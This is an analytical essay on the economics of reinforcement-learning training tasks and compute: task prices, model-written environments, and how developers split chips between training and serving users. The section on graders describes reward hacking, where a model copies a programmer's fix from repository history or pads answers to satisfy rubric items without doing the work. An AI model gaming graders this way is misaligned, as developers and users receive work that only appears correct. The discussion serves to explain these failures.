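If the model solves a task 2% of the time, about six in seven groups of eight attempts contain no success and are wasted. Most groups of 64 contain at least one success, but each group takes eight times as much compute.

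Buyers of tasks use a similar cut-off. An early 2026 study by Barber and Denain for Epoch AI drew on 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. Several wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. If a model never solves a task, the task may be impossible, so a buyer would want proof that a person had solved it without seeing the answer.

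Tasks also become less useful for training as the model improves. One interviewee suggested a mix of tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. The 0% tasks become learnable after some training, and a developer might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A developer therefore has to keep adding harder tasks, even if it never increases its compute.

### A code repository and a copied spreadsheet

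A typical coding environment is a repository frozen just before a programmer fixed a bug, along with tools for editing files and running code. The task is to fix the bug, and the grader runs the repository's tests. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public collection of such tasks, builds them automatically. A language model reads the repository and writes the installation instructions. Software then runs the tests before and after applying the programmer's own fix, and keeps the task only if:

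- at least one test fails before the fix
- every test that failed now passes
- no test that passed before now fails.

Of about 450,000 proposed code changes, 21,336 became tasks, or fewer than 5%.

To train models on office work, developers often use copies of business software. In a copy of Excel, a task might be to turn a table of raw sales data into a pivot table of revenue by region. The grader compares the model's spreadsheet with a reference solution. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often supports only one.

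### Prices and spending

Barber and Denain mostly heard prices between $200 and $2,000 per task. A complex software task could cost $20,000, but this was rare. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack about $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

The environment can be a small part of a task's total cost. If a $20,000 website copy supports 200 tasks, it adds $100 to the cost of each. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies, which would cost several million dollars at that price, and that developers reuse them for later models.

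Labour is probably the larger cost. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, $2,000 pays for five hours. Labour is much cheaper in China, where platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $75) for a task that can take hours, as Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports.

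Spending has risen quickly. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from AI developers, and Mercor paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (2026). Riley's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (2026) reports that the company raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion. The valuation of AfterQuery, a smaller rival, rose from $300 million in April to $3.2 billion in September, according to TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷*.

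These companies also sell example answers and evaluations, so their revenue overstates spending on RL tasks. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* includes an estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with US data companies, which overstates their spending on RL tasks for the same reason. But vendors' revenue leaves out the tasks that developers build themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that developers had been building substantially more of their own.

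### Graders that a model can fool

The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended work. In a coding environment, for example, the model may search the web for the solution or find the programmer's fix in the repository's later history.

Suppose in a group of eight rollouts, one fixes the bug, one copies the fix from the later history and six fail. The grader gives the first two the same score, so each has an advantage of +1.7, and training reinforces copying as strongly as debugging. If copying is easier, the model may soon do it in all eight rollouts, which would waste the group's compute.

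Graders can also reject correct work, which teaches the model to avoid good solutions. SWE-bench Verified is a well-known set of coding problems that people screened by hand. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a check of 138 of the problems found substantial flaws in 59.4%, and OpenAI has stopped using the set.

Barber and Denain's interviewees generally saw quality control, including finding these faults, as the main bottleneck. One founder said that making a grader robust takes "many many iterations". Another said that experts were fairly easy to find, but that managing them and checking their work was hard. A researcher worried about contractors who secretly use language models to write the tasks. One founder said that quality control was what held back the company's revenue.

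Some suppliers exploit weak checks. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan. Only the first 5% of the data was careful work, and the rest was padding. Large buyers now test each supplier's data by training models with and without it, which itself uses compute. They permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't help.

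### Whether tasks or chips run out first

Erdil and colleagues, of Mechanize, estimated in August 2025 how much compute a developer would soon use on each task. They valued the compute at $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged for Grok 4's output:

compute per task = tokens per rollout × price per token × rollouts per run × number of runs

A task with 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each uses $480 of compute in one run. Developers use each task in several experiments and final runs, so Erdil and colleagues assumed five runs, or $2,400 per task.

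The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the next year. At $1,000 per task, $1 billion buys a million tasks, which would use $2.4 billion of compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026, so a million tasks would use about an eighth of that amount.

Not all R&D compute goes to RL, however. If OpenAI used $5 billion of it for RL, including experiments, it would need about 2.1 million tasks at $2,400 of compute each. Published collections are far smaller. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel, and at the same rate these would use only $59 million of compute. Unless large developers have private collections many times this size, they would run out of tasks well before using $5 billion of compute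 this way.

The answer changes a lot with the length of rollouts and the number of runs.

| Assumption | Compute per task | Tasks needed to use $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $2,400 | 2.1 million |
| 100,000 tokens per rollout | $480 | 10.4 million |
| 20 runs instead of 5 | $9,600 | 520,000 |
| 5 million tokens per rollout | $24,000 | 210,000 |

Erdil and colleagues said the 100,000-token figure was already common in 2025. They cite an Epoch AI finding that transcripts were getting about five times longer each year. OpenAI's R&D compute is only roughly doubling each year. If both trends continued and the price per token stayed the same, the number of tasks needed to use up the budget would fall by 60% a year. Cheaper tokens would slow that fall, but longer tasks generally make chips scarcer relative to tasks. Longer tasks also cost more to build and take longer to run,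 so the limit on elapsed time matters too.

A task can be reused to train successive models only until they solve it too reliably. Cheng, Xie and colleagues also found that training on a small set of problems eventually led to overfitting within a single run.

The $2,400 estimate may be too high to compare with a compute budget. Erdil and colleagues used the price customers pay, which makes sense if the developer could have sold the same chip time, but a compute budget measures what the chips cost the developer. If a million tokens cost $5 to generate, a million tasks would cost $0.8 billion, and the developer would need three times as many tasks to fill the same budget. The estimate also leaves out the trainer's chips, which biases it downward.

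A lack of money does not seem to keep developers from buying more tasks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* covers the first half of 2026 and includes spending on serving as well as research. Half of the $1 billion that Anthropic had discussed would be less than 6% of that expense. Erdil and colleagues' figures imply a much higher ratio of task spending to compute spending for RL alone, since a $1,000 task would use $2,400 of compute. Developers may be making many tasks themselves, reusing them more often or using less compute for RL than these calculations assume.

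Erdil and colleagues argue that tasks and compute are complementary, so a developer that spends $2,400 on compute for a task shouldn't save money by using a $100 task that teaches little. They predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within a year. About halfway through that year, Barber and Denain still found prices mostly below $2,000, lower than the argument suggested.

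A developer entering a new field may need only about two thousand good tasks to make a noticeable difference. Mercor reported that specialists wrote 1,928 tasks to train Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters. The model's first-attempt success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, according to EconoTimes. At $2,000 each, the training tasks would have cost under $4 million. Mercor sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in the result, and a gain on similar tasks doesn't show how far the skills transfer.

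### Environments that models write

The strongest reason to expect more tasks is that language models can now write much of the environment and the grader. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes software that generated 1,000 environments, each with its own database, for everyday settings such as shopping, finance and travel. Each step of RL then used 1,024 copies of environments at a time. Because code and a database determine what happens after each action, a grader can check what the model changed.

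In *ReSyn* (2026), a language model takes a few keywords and writes a reasoning puzzle as a program. One part of the program generates new instances of the puzzle and another checks the answers. The model doesn't have to solve the puzzles it writes, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. The collection of puzzles was over ten times as large and varied as those in earlier work.

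*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) applies the same idea to copied websites. In one example, the task is to sort apartment listings by price and report the name and price of the first one. The language model that writes the task also writes a program that queries the site's data directly. This program first confirms that the task is possible and later grades answers. If the prices in the database change, the program can work out the new answer without a person.

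Breaking working software is another way to make tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-smith, in which a model introduces subtle errors into a repository, reverses earlier fixes or combines several small bugs into a harder one. An automated check keeps the bug only if at least one existing test now fails. The original code proves that a solution exists, and the model that wrote the bug doesn't need to be good enough to find it.

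But not all automatically written environments work. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of the tasks in unchecked, model-written web environments could be completed within the allowed number of steps. Simple rule-based checks missed many of the faults that blocked tasks, and so did a single review by a language model. Small models trained in the unchecked environments learned little, and faults in the environments caused many of their failures. Training in verified environments worked better, and adding rewards for partial progress worked best.

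Suppose model-written tasks cost nothing, 48.6% of them work, and hand-made tasks cost $1,000 and all work. On Mechanize's figures, the total cost per working task would be:

- $3,400 for hand-made tasks ($1,000 plus $2,400 of compute)
- about $4,900 for model-written tasks if the developer runs them all five times ($2,400 / 0.486)
- about $2,900 for model-written tasks if the developer drops those that never succeed in the first run.

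Cheap tasks can therefore be worth using even if half of them are broken, as long as the developer filters them early. However, the filter removes some very hard but solvable tasks, which may be the most useful later. It also keeps tasks that the model solves by fooling the grader, since these look like successes.

Tasks written by language models can also be too easy. *AutoGym* (2026) notes that when a model writes a task in one pass, models of the same class can generally solve it, and another model often has to judge the answers in place of a real check. Tasks this easy do little to improve a frontier model, because nearly every rollout succeeds. *AutoGym* therefore starts with a blueprint that sets out the valid solutions and how to check them. Software then builds the environment around the blueprint and adds distractors to make the task harder.

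### Tasks from real use

A company with a popular product can also turn what its users do into training tasks. Kourabi and Patel credit such data with letting Cursor and Windsurf, another maker of coding tools, train competitive models without the resources of a large developer. Google has an even larger potential source in Docs, Sheets and Gmail, though Kourabi and Patel think internal politics may delay its use. They also believe buyers are acquiring failed start-ups for their private code, which can be made into new coding environments.

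Records of real work fetch high prices in China. Huxiu reports offers of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a complex job. The founder of one profitable app asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice, and the friend suggested he give up the product and sell data instead.

To turn a record of work into a task, someone still has to recreate the starting point, make sure the job is possible and decide what counts as success. Software owners can also restrict access. Amazon blocks most AI agents from its shopping site, and Google has made it harder to extract data from Gmail for use in a copy of the service.

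Open collections reduce the need for each developer to do all this alone. Prime Intellect runs a public hub for environments and pays outsiders to contribute. Contributions include AI research problems and textbook questions. Rivals can use the same tasks, so open collections raise the total supply without giving any one developer much of an advantage.

### Fields where success is hard to check

The supply of tasks is much better in some fields than in others. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 public benchmarks to the tasks that make up US occupations. Only 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five benchmark questions. These included 29 of the 36 computing and mathematics occupations but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Private training tasks may cover more, and Mercor has an interest in showing a gap that it could fill. But the interviewees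 also said that code and mathematics tasks came first and are still the most plentiful.

More tasks in a well-covered field may not make up for a shortage elsewhere. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but that training on them transfers less well to other abilities. Even in code, a grader that only runs tests gives the same score to a well-designed solution and a clumsy one if both pass.

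Tasks in law and medicine often have no equivalent of a test suite, and having experts grade every rollout would be expensive. If a lawyer paid $400 an hour spent 15 minutes on each of 64 rollouts for one task, grading them would cost $6,400, compared with $480 to generate them.

Rubrics avoid most of that cost. An expert writes a list of criteria once, such as which risks a contract review must identify, and a language model scores every rollout against it. Kourabi and Patel report that people still write most rubrics, though some companies are trying to have models write them. A rubric is easier to game than a test suite, because a model can learn to mention every item on the list without giving sound advice. The list may also omit what makes one answer better than another.

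RL needs a grader that can reliably tell good attempts from bad ones. When developers don't have one, they can use supervised fine-tuning instead, which needs only one good example per task. But an expert or a strong model has to produce each example, and more rollout chips don't help with that. Developers with spare chips therefore have a reason to use them first on code and other easily checked work, even where better legal or medical models would be worth more to their customers.

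## Competition between deployment and training for the same chips

A GPU that generates rollouts could serve paying users instead, and similar hardware can pretrain the next model. When chips are scarce, more users can mean less training. But users also bring in money that buys more chips, so the effect on training depends on whether the supply of chips grows faster than users' demand for them.

### How developers divide their compute

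Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference for users and about $5 billion on R&D compute, made up of $3 billion for training and about $2 billion for research. The research figure is partly a guess, because the reports gave only a $1 billion charge that spread the cost over several years, and Epoch AI assumed two years. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter.

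Epoch AI relies on press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models and had a 40% gross margin on revenue of $4.5 billion. The other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, would be the cost of inference. This figure is probably a little high, since it treats every cost of serving customers as compute.

Anthropic's IPO filing provides the most recent breakdown of compute spending. Most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D, and less than a third went to serving Claude's customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

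| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference for users | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | over $4.4 billion | under $3 billion | over 59% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
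| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The OpenAI figures for 2025 combine two estimates, a roughly even split from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion from its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, published their accounts when they sold shares in January 2026.

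The share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to R&D fell by about a third in a year, but the amount still rose by about 60%. This pattern may have continued in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If about $19 billion of that went to R&D, in line with an earlier projection, the R&D share would fall again, to 38%, while the amount would more than double.

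The share of Anthropic's compute spending that goes to R&D has not clearly fallen. The company spent more on R&D compute in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. It spent at most $3 billion on serving in those six months, little more than in all of 2025, although revenue was three and a half times as high. The spending categories may differ between the two periods, but a difference this large suggests that revenue can grow much faster than the number of chips needed to earn it.

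The split also depends on whose chips are counted. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and OpenAI's figures presumably leave that compute out. Epoch AI thinks that compute could be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding that much to the 2024 figures would lower R&D's share from 74% to 59%. Anthropic pays for the chips on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve Claude, so its figures probably include them.

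### Final runs and experiments

The training runs that produce released models use a minority of R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models the developer never releases.

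These shares are rough. Much of the OpenAI estimate rests on GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumed was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip-hour, running 60,000 chips for 120 days would cost about $350 million, out of roughly $500 million for all the final runs. MiniMax's higher share depends on a video model, Hailuo 02, that may account for 40% of its final training. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%. Denain and Wu also measured spending, and chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

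Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, with 50 for users, 5 for final training runs and 45 for other R&D, and users then need 10 more. Cancelling the final runs would free only 5 of those units. If all 10 come from other R&D, that work shrinks by 22% and the final runs stay at full size. Experiments are also easier to postpone, because a developer can stop one and restart it at night, while pausing a final run leaves thousands of linked chips idle.

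Growing user demand is therefore likely to reduce the compute available for experiments before it limits the size of the largest training run. With fewer experiments, developers would make worse choices of data, graders and RL settings for the next model. RL may be particularly affected because it depends on many such experiments.

The same shares mean that a developer could make its final training runs much larger without more chips. OpenAI's final runs used about 7% of its total compute in 2024, so doubling them would have required another 7% of that total. This may no longer hold, since the figures come from 2024 and 2025, when RL was a smaller part of training.

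### World supply and demand for tokens

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold. If both rates continue, the ratio of demand to capacity will rise about 2.9-fold a year.

The levels look much less alarming than the growth rates. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could run a model like Kimi K2.6 at 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 input tokens, or 500 million for requests with 128,000. Nobody measures demand directly, so Epoch AI used three proxies.

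| Proxy | Estimate, tokens per second | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Google's count for all its platforms | 1.2 billion, input and output | Includes search summaries, which may not need a large model |
| Exponential View's total for all providers | about 5 billion, input and output | Unknown mix of models |
| Software engineers who use AI daily | 200 million to 4 billion, output only | Assumes all of them use as much as staff at Apple or Meta |

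At eight input tokens for each output token, the 5 billion tokens would include about 560 million output tokens, or 3% of what the chips could produce on short requests. For engineers, Epoch AI starts from reports that some at Apple can spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. It applies the resulting range, 1 million to 25 million output tokens a day per engineer, to about 14 million engineers. At the top of that range and with long inputs, demand would be eight times what the chips could supply. But the $300 is a spending limit, so the top of the range describes possible demand more than actual use.

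The tenfold growth rate comes only from the first two proxies, and both count tokens regardless of model size. If the number of tokens grew tenfold in a year while the average chip time per token fell to a third, demand for chips would grow only 3.3-fold, about as fast as supply. Longer inputs push demand up, because they raise the chip time for each output token. Providers also cut prices over the period, so some of the growth in tokens is a response to cheaper tokens and might not continue at a fixed price.

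Supply for agents has since grown faster than the May figure implied. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the world's capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. That is still well below the tenfold growth in demand, but it would delay a shortage. If capacity were four times demand, it would run out in about 21 months at 4.6-fold growth, rather than about 15 months at 3.4-fold growth.

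The growth rates are consistent with a coming shortage but don't establish one. Prices and quotas are better evidence because they reflect how buyers and sellers of compute behave.

### Quotas and expensive short-term chips

By May 2026, the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic lowered its customers' usage limits at peak hours and gave them incentives to use Claude at other times. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, more than twice what it spent on all its compute in 2025.

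By the third quarter, half of Anthropic's compute bill was for chips on short-term contracts. According to the amended filing, quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), $5.0 billion of this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity. Partly as a result, Anthropic's compute expense rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in a single quarter. More research could also have raised that expense, since it covers both research and serving (Sacra, *Anthropic*).

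Anthropic's quotas are weak evidence that serving users delayed training, because a company that put training first would also ration usage. Anthropic devoted most of its compute to R&D in the first half of 2026, and the quotas were in place for at least part of that period. It could have lifted them by moving research chips to customers, but it evidently chose to keep many of those chips in research. This suggests that users felt the shortage at least as much as researchers did.

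Half-year totals can hide short conflicts, however. A surge in demand after a popular release could take chips from research for several weeks without changing the half-year split much. Researchers may also have wanted far more compute, even though they got most of the total.

### Buying chips from the rest of the market

A developer can serve more users without taking chips from training if the added revenue pays for a larger fleet. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and that OpenAI's has been growing threefold a year. Suppose a developer uses 60 units of compute for R&D and 40 to serve users. If the number of users doubles and the added revenue buys 60 more units, the developer can use 80 units to serve users and 80 for R&D. R&D then has 20 more units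 than before, even though its share of the total has fallen from 60% to 50%.

One developer can do this quickly because the world's chips are spread across many other users. The median estimates in the table come from Epoch AI.

| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
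| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |
| Total | 6.1 million |

In May, Epoch AI judged that these five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The result depends on how soon after sale new chips start running. If the delay is three months, about 16 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the five had 38% of them. If it is six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five had 51%. The remaining chips probably ran open-weight models, smaller developers' models, image generators and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

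A leading developer can outbid many of these users, but only for so long. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI and Anthropic starting with 20% of the world's compute between them and quadrupling it every year while the world's total triples:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. If the world's total grows only 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, their share would double in about 1.6 years and reach about 80% in 3.2. The limit would come even sooner if Google and Meta also raised their share.

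Outbidding others for chips redistributes the supply but does not increase it in the short run. For example, the Colossus deal gave Anthropic about 300,000 H100 equivalents that xAI could otherwise have used for its own models. xAI was expanding Colossus 2 at the same time, so it did not necessarily cut its training. But total compute across all developers can grow only as fast as chipmakers and data centre builders can add capacity, and growing demand from users then has to displace other uses.

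### Using the quiet hours

Rollouts can run at night on serving chips that would otherwise be idle. Suppose users need 100 chips for 12 hours during the day and 40 for the 12 hours at night. A developer that wants to serve everyone has to keep 100 chips, which leaves 60 idle at night, or 720 chip-hours a day for rollouts. Peak-hour quotas change how much idle capacity the developer has and when.

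If incentives persuade users to move some of their work from day to night, so that they need 85 chips by day and 55 by night, the total work and the 720 chip-hours of spare time stay the same. But 15 chips are now free around the clock, and another 30 are free only at night. The developer can add the 15 to a training cluster, if their location and network links suit it, or run long experiments on them. An off-peak discount can therefore help pretraining, which can't make good use of chips that are free for only half the day.

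The remaining night-time capacity suits short rollouts best. An eight-hour rollout must start in the first four hours of a 12-hour window to finish in time, unless the software can save it or move it to other chips. For developers with customers around the world, demand also drops less, and for fewer hours, than the example assumes.

A developer may not be able to reassign every chip that serves its models to training. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google and Microsoft's own platforms used about 10% of Anthropic's total compute in 2025 to serve Claude, and notes that developers may lack operational control over such chips. Developers can count on using spare chips for training during low-demand hours only in the fleets they run themselves.

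### Why training and inference budgets might grow together

Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, argued in 2024 that a developer should use comparable amounts of compute for training a model and for running it, because each kind of compute can partly replace the other. For example, a better-trained model needs less reasoning to reach the same answer.

A simple version of the theory uses T for training compute, i for inference compute per request and N for the number of requests:

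quality = T^a × i^b

total compute = T + N × i

The exponents a and b measure how much quality improves with each kind of compute. For any given quality, total compute is lowest when:

inference compute / training compute = b / a

The ratio does not depend on the number of requests. If the two kinds of compute are equally effective (a = b), the developer should spend the same on each, however many users it has. The table shows four cases where a = b.

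| Case | Training | Requests | Compute per request | Inference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Four times the requests, same model | 100 | 400 | 1 | 400 | 500 |
| Four times the requests, more training | 200 | 400 | 0.5 | 200 | 400 |
| Four times the requests, no extra chips | 100 | 400 | 0.25 | 100 | 200 |

In the third case, the developer doubles its training compute and halves the compute for each request. Quality stays the same and total compute falls from 500 to 400, so growth in use is a reason to train more. In the fourth case, no more chips are available. An equal split between training and deployment is still best, so the developer should keep its training compute the same and cut the compute for each request to a quarter, which lowers quality. Anthropic's choice to keep most of its compute in R&D while it limited its users is at least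 consistent with this.

The best ratio depends on exponents that nobody knows well. Ord estimates that ten times the RL compute is worth about three times the inference, which implies that a developer should use about twice as much compute for inference as for RL. In his other comparison, 100 times the training compute is worth 1,000 times the inference, which implies using 1.5 times as much for pretraining as for inference. Together, these ratios would give pretraining 50% of the compute, inference 33% and RL 17%. Ord's conversions are rough, so the example mainly shows that weak returns to RL lower its best share, but not to zero.

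Real budgets are hard to compare with the theory because the theory covers one model over its whole life. In 2024, OpenAI's final training runs cost far less than inference, but its R&D as a whole cost far more than inference. Training spending therefore looks lower than the theory predicts if only final runs count as training, and higher if experiments count too. Experiments probably should count in part, because developers use them to learn how to train a better model with the same compute.

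A growing company trains models this year for a larger user base next year. OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D spending in 2024 was nearly three times its inference spending that year, but about 60% of its inference spending in 2025. A high R&D share can therefore reflect fast growth, and it should fall as growth slows, even if no chips move from training to inference.

The theory is least reliable at the frontier. Longer reasoning can't always replace training, since a model may fail at some tasks however long it reasons, and users may not wait for a slow answer. The theory also assumes that the developer can wait for the benefits of training, but a company short of cash may prefer to serve today's customers, even if more training would lower its costs next year.

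### Developers' own agents

Developers now use large amounts of inference themselves, mainly for agents that write code and run experiments. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Epoch AI found in October that the list-price value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling roughly every month.

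Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who each use $2,400 of compute a day at list prices, 250 days a year. The annual bill is $600 million. If the compute costs half the list price to provide, as Epoch AI guesses for OpenAI's models, the company spends $300 million. That is under 2% of the $19 billion projected for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2026. If spending kept doubling every month, as it has recently, it would reach about $19 billion a year in six months and use the whole R&D compute budget. The actual starting point may be higher, because a few very heavy users can raise the average well above the median.

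A developer can schedule its agents' work, which it can't do with customers' requests. It can run the agents at night, give them a smaller model or stop them when demand peaks. But a researcher who relies on agents during the working day loses time when they stop, and agents working on a difficult problem may need the most capable model, which is also in shortest supply.

Whether agents slow training depends on what they achieve with the chips. If they take 10% of the compute available for experiments, the remaining experiments have to be at least 11% (1/0.9) more useful on average to make up for it. Agents could plausibly achieve that by finding faulty graders or stopping failing runs early, but agents that mostly propose more experiments would add to the queue for chips.

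Developers probably count spending on agents as R&D, along with spending on rollouts and synthetic data. A developer's reported R&D share could therefore stay the same from one year to the next while more of it went to agents and less to training.

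## Paying for compute from usage instead of capital raised in advance

A developer pays for a pretraining run months before it can sell the model's output, while customers pay for inference as they use it. If more of a model's ability comes from long reasoning during inference, the developer might need less money from investors and lenders.

Suppose a developer can get the same improvement by spending an extra $1 billion on training or an extra $1 of inference on each request:

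requests at which the costs are equal = $1 billion / $1 = 1 billion

| Requests over the model's life | Extra training, per request | Extra reasoning, per request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $100 | $1 |
| 1 billion | $1 | $1 |
| 10 billion | $0.10 | $1 |

Longer reasoning is cheaper below a billion requests. Above that, the recurring cost that Ord describes makes it more expensive.

At 10 million requests a day, the two options cost the same after 100 days. The developer that chose training needed the whole $1 billion before the first request, while the one that chose longer reasoning pays $10 million a day and, if customers pay after 30 days, never has to cover more than about $300 million at once. It also loses much less if nobody wants the product.

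This comparison assumes that the developer can rent chips by the day. Rent of $10 million a day comes to about $18 billion over five years. If two thirds of that repays the cost of the chips and buildings, their owner has to spend about $12 billion before the chips serve any requests. A 100-day training run that costs $1 billion also comes to $10 million a day, so it needs the same chips and the same $12 billion. When the chips are used for serving, customers pay the rent instead of investors.

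Rollouts are a form of inference, but nobody buys their output, so the developer has to pay for them in advance. If $600 million of a $1 billion training budget goes to rollouts, the developer needs the full $1 billion before it can sell the model. A shift from pretraining to RL therefore does little to reduce the need for capital, except where rollouts run on serving chips that would otherwise sit idle. Only a shift towards test-time compute lets the developer pay for compute with what customers spend on usage.

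### Anthropic's revenue and compute bill

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 more than covered its spending on compute and infrastructure. The company had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). That spending was 55% of revenue, down from 160% in 2025.

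Only $2.4 billion of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic therefore earned almost $7 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving, more than the $5 in Dylan Patel's example of a developer that funds training from inference profits. The surplus covered the other $6.5 billion of compute, which went mostly to research and training, including rollouts.

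Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash flow for the half-year at +$3.9 billion and notes that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Anthropic had therefore paid for most of the compute it had already used with revenue from customers rather than investors' money.

Paying for compute from usage depended on Anthropic's revenue growing faster than its compute bill, but in the third quarter the bill grew faster. Revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter to $17.0 billion, while compute and infrastructure costs rose 77% to $9.9 billion, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, which Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) attributes mainly to expensive short-term compute.

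Anthropic's $567 million operating loss in the third quarter is weak evidence that customers can't cover the cost of compute. The loss includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without those charges, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. But the company paid extra for compute because it had not reserved enough capacity in advance. To avoid paying extra, it has to sign long contracts before it knows how much compute customers will use.

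### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Reports of Anthropic's future commitments ranged from $475 billion to $900 billion within three weeks, mainly because they counted different things. Kahn gives one total for cloud contracts and another that adds chip leases. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, adds an estimate for chips that suppliers will deliver from 2028. Anthropic left the overall total blank in its first filing. It first filled in the total in an amendment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026) and revised it eight days later (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

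| Total | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $276 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Sean |
| $390 billion | An earlier figure for those three, plus up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI | Kahn |
| $475 billion | The $390 billion plus smaller cloud contracts | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of signed deals, plus $125–150 billion estimated for 2028–2031 | Forlini |
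| Up to $750 billion | Cloud contracts plus chip leases | Kahn |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations to 2045, nearly all for compute | EconoTimes |

Even the largest total leaves out contracts without a fixed price, which Anthropic estimated in early November could cost another $150–175 billion.

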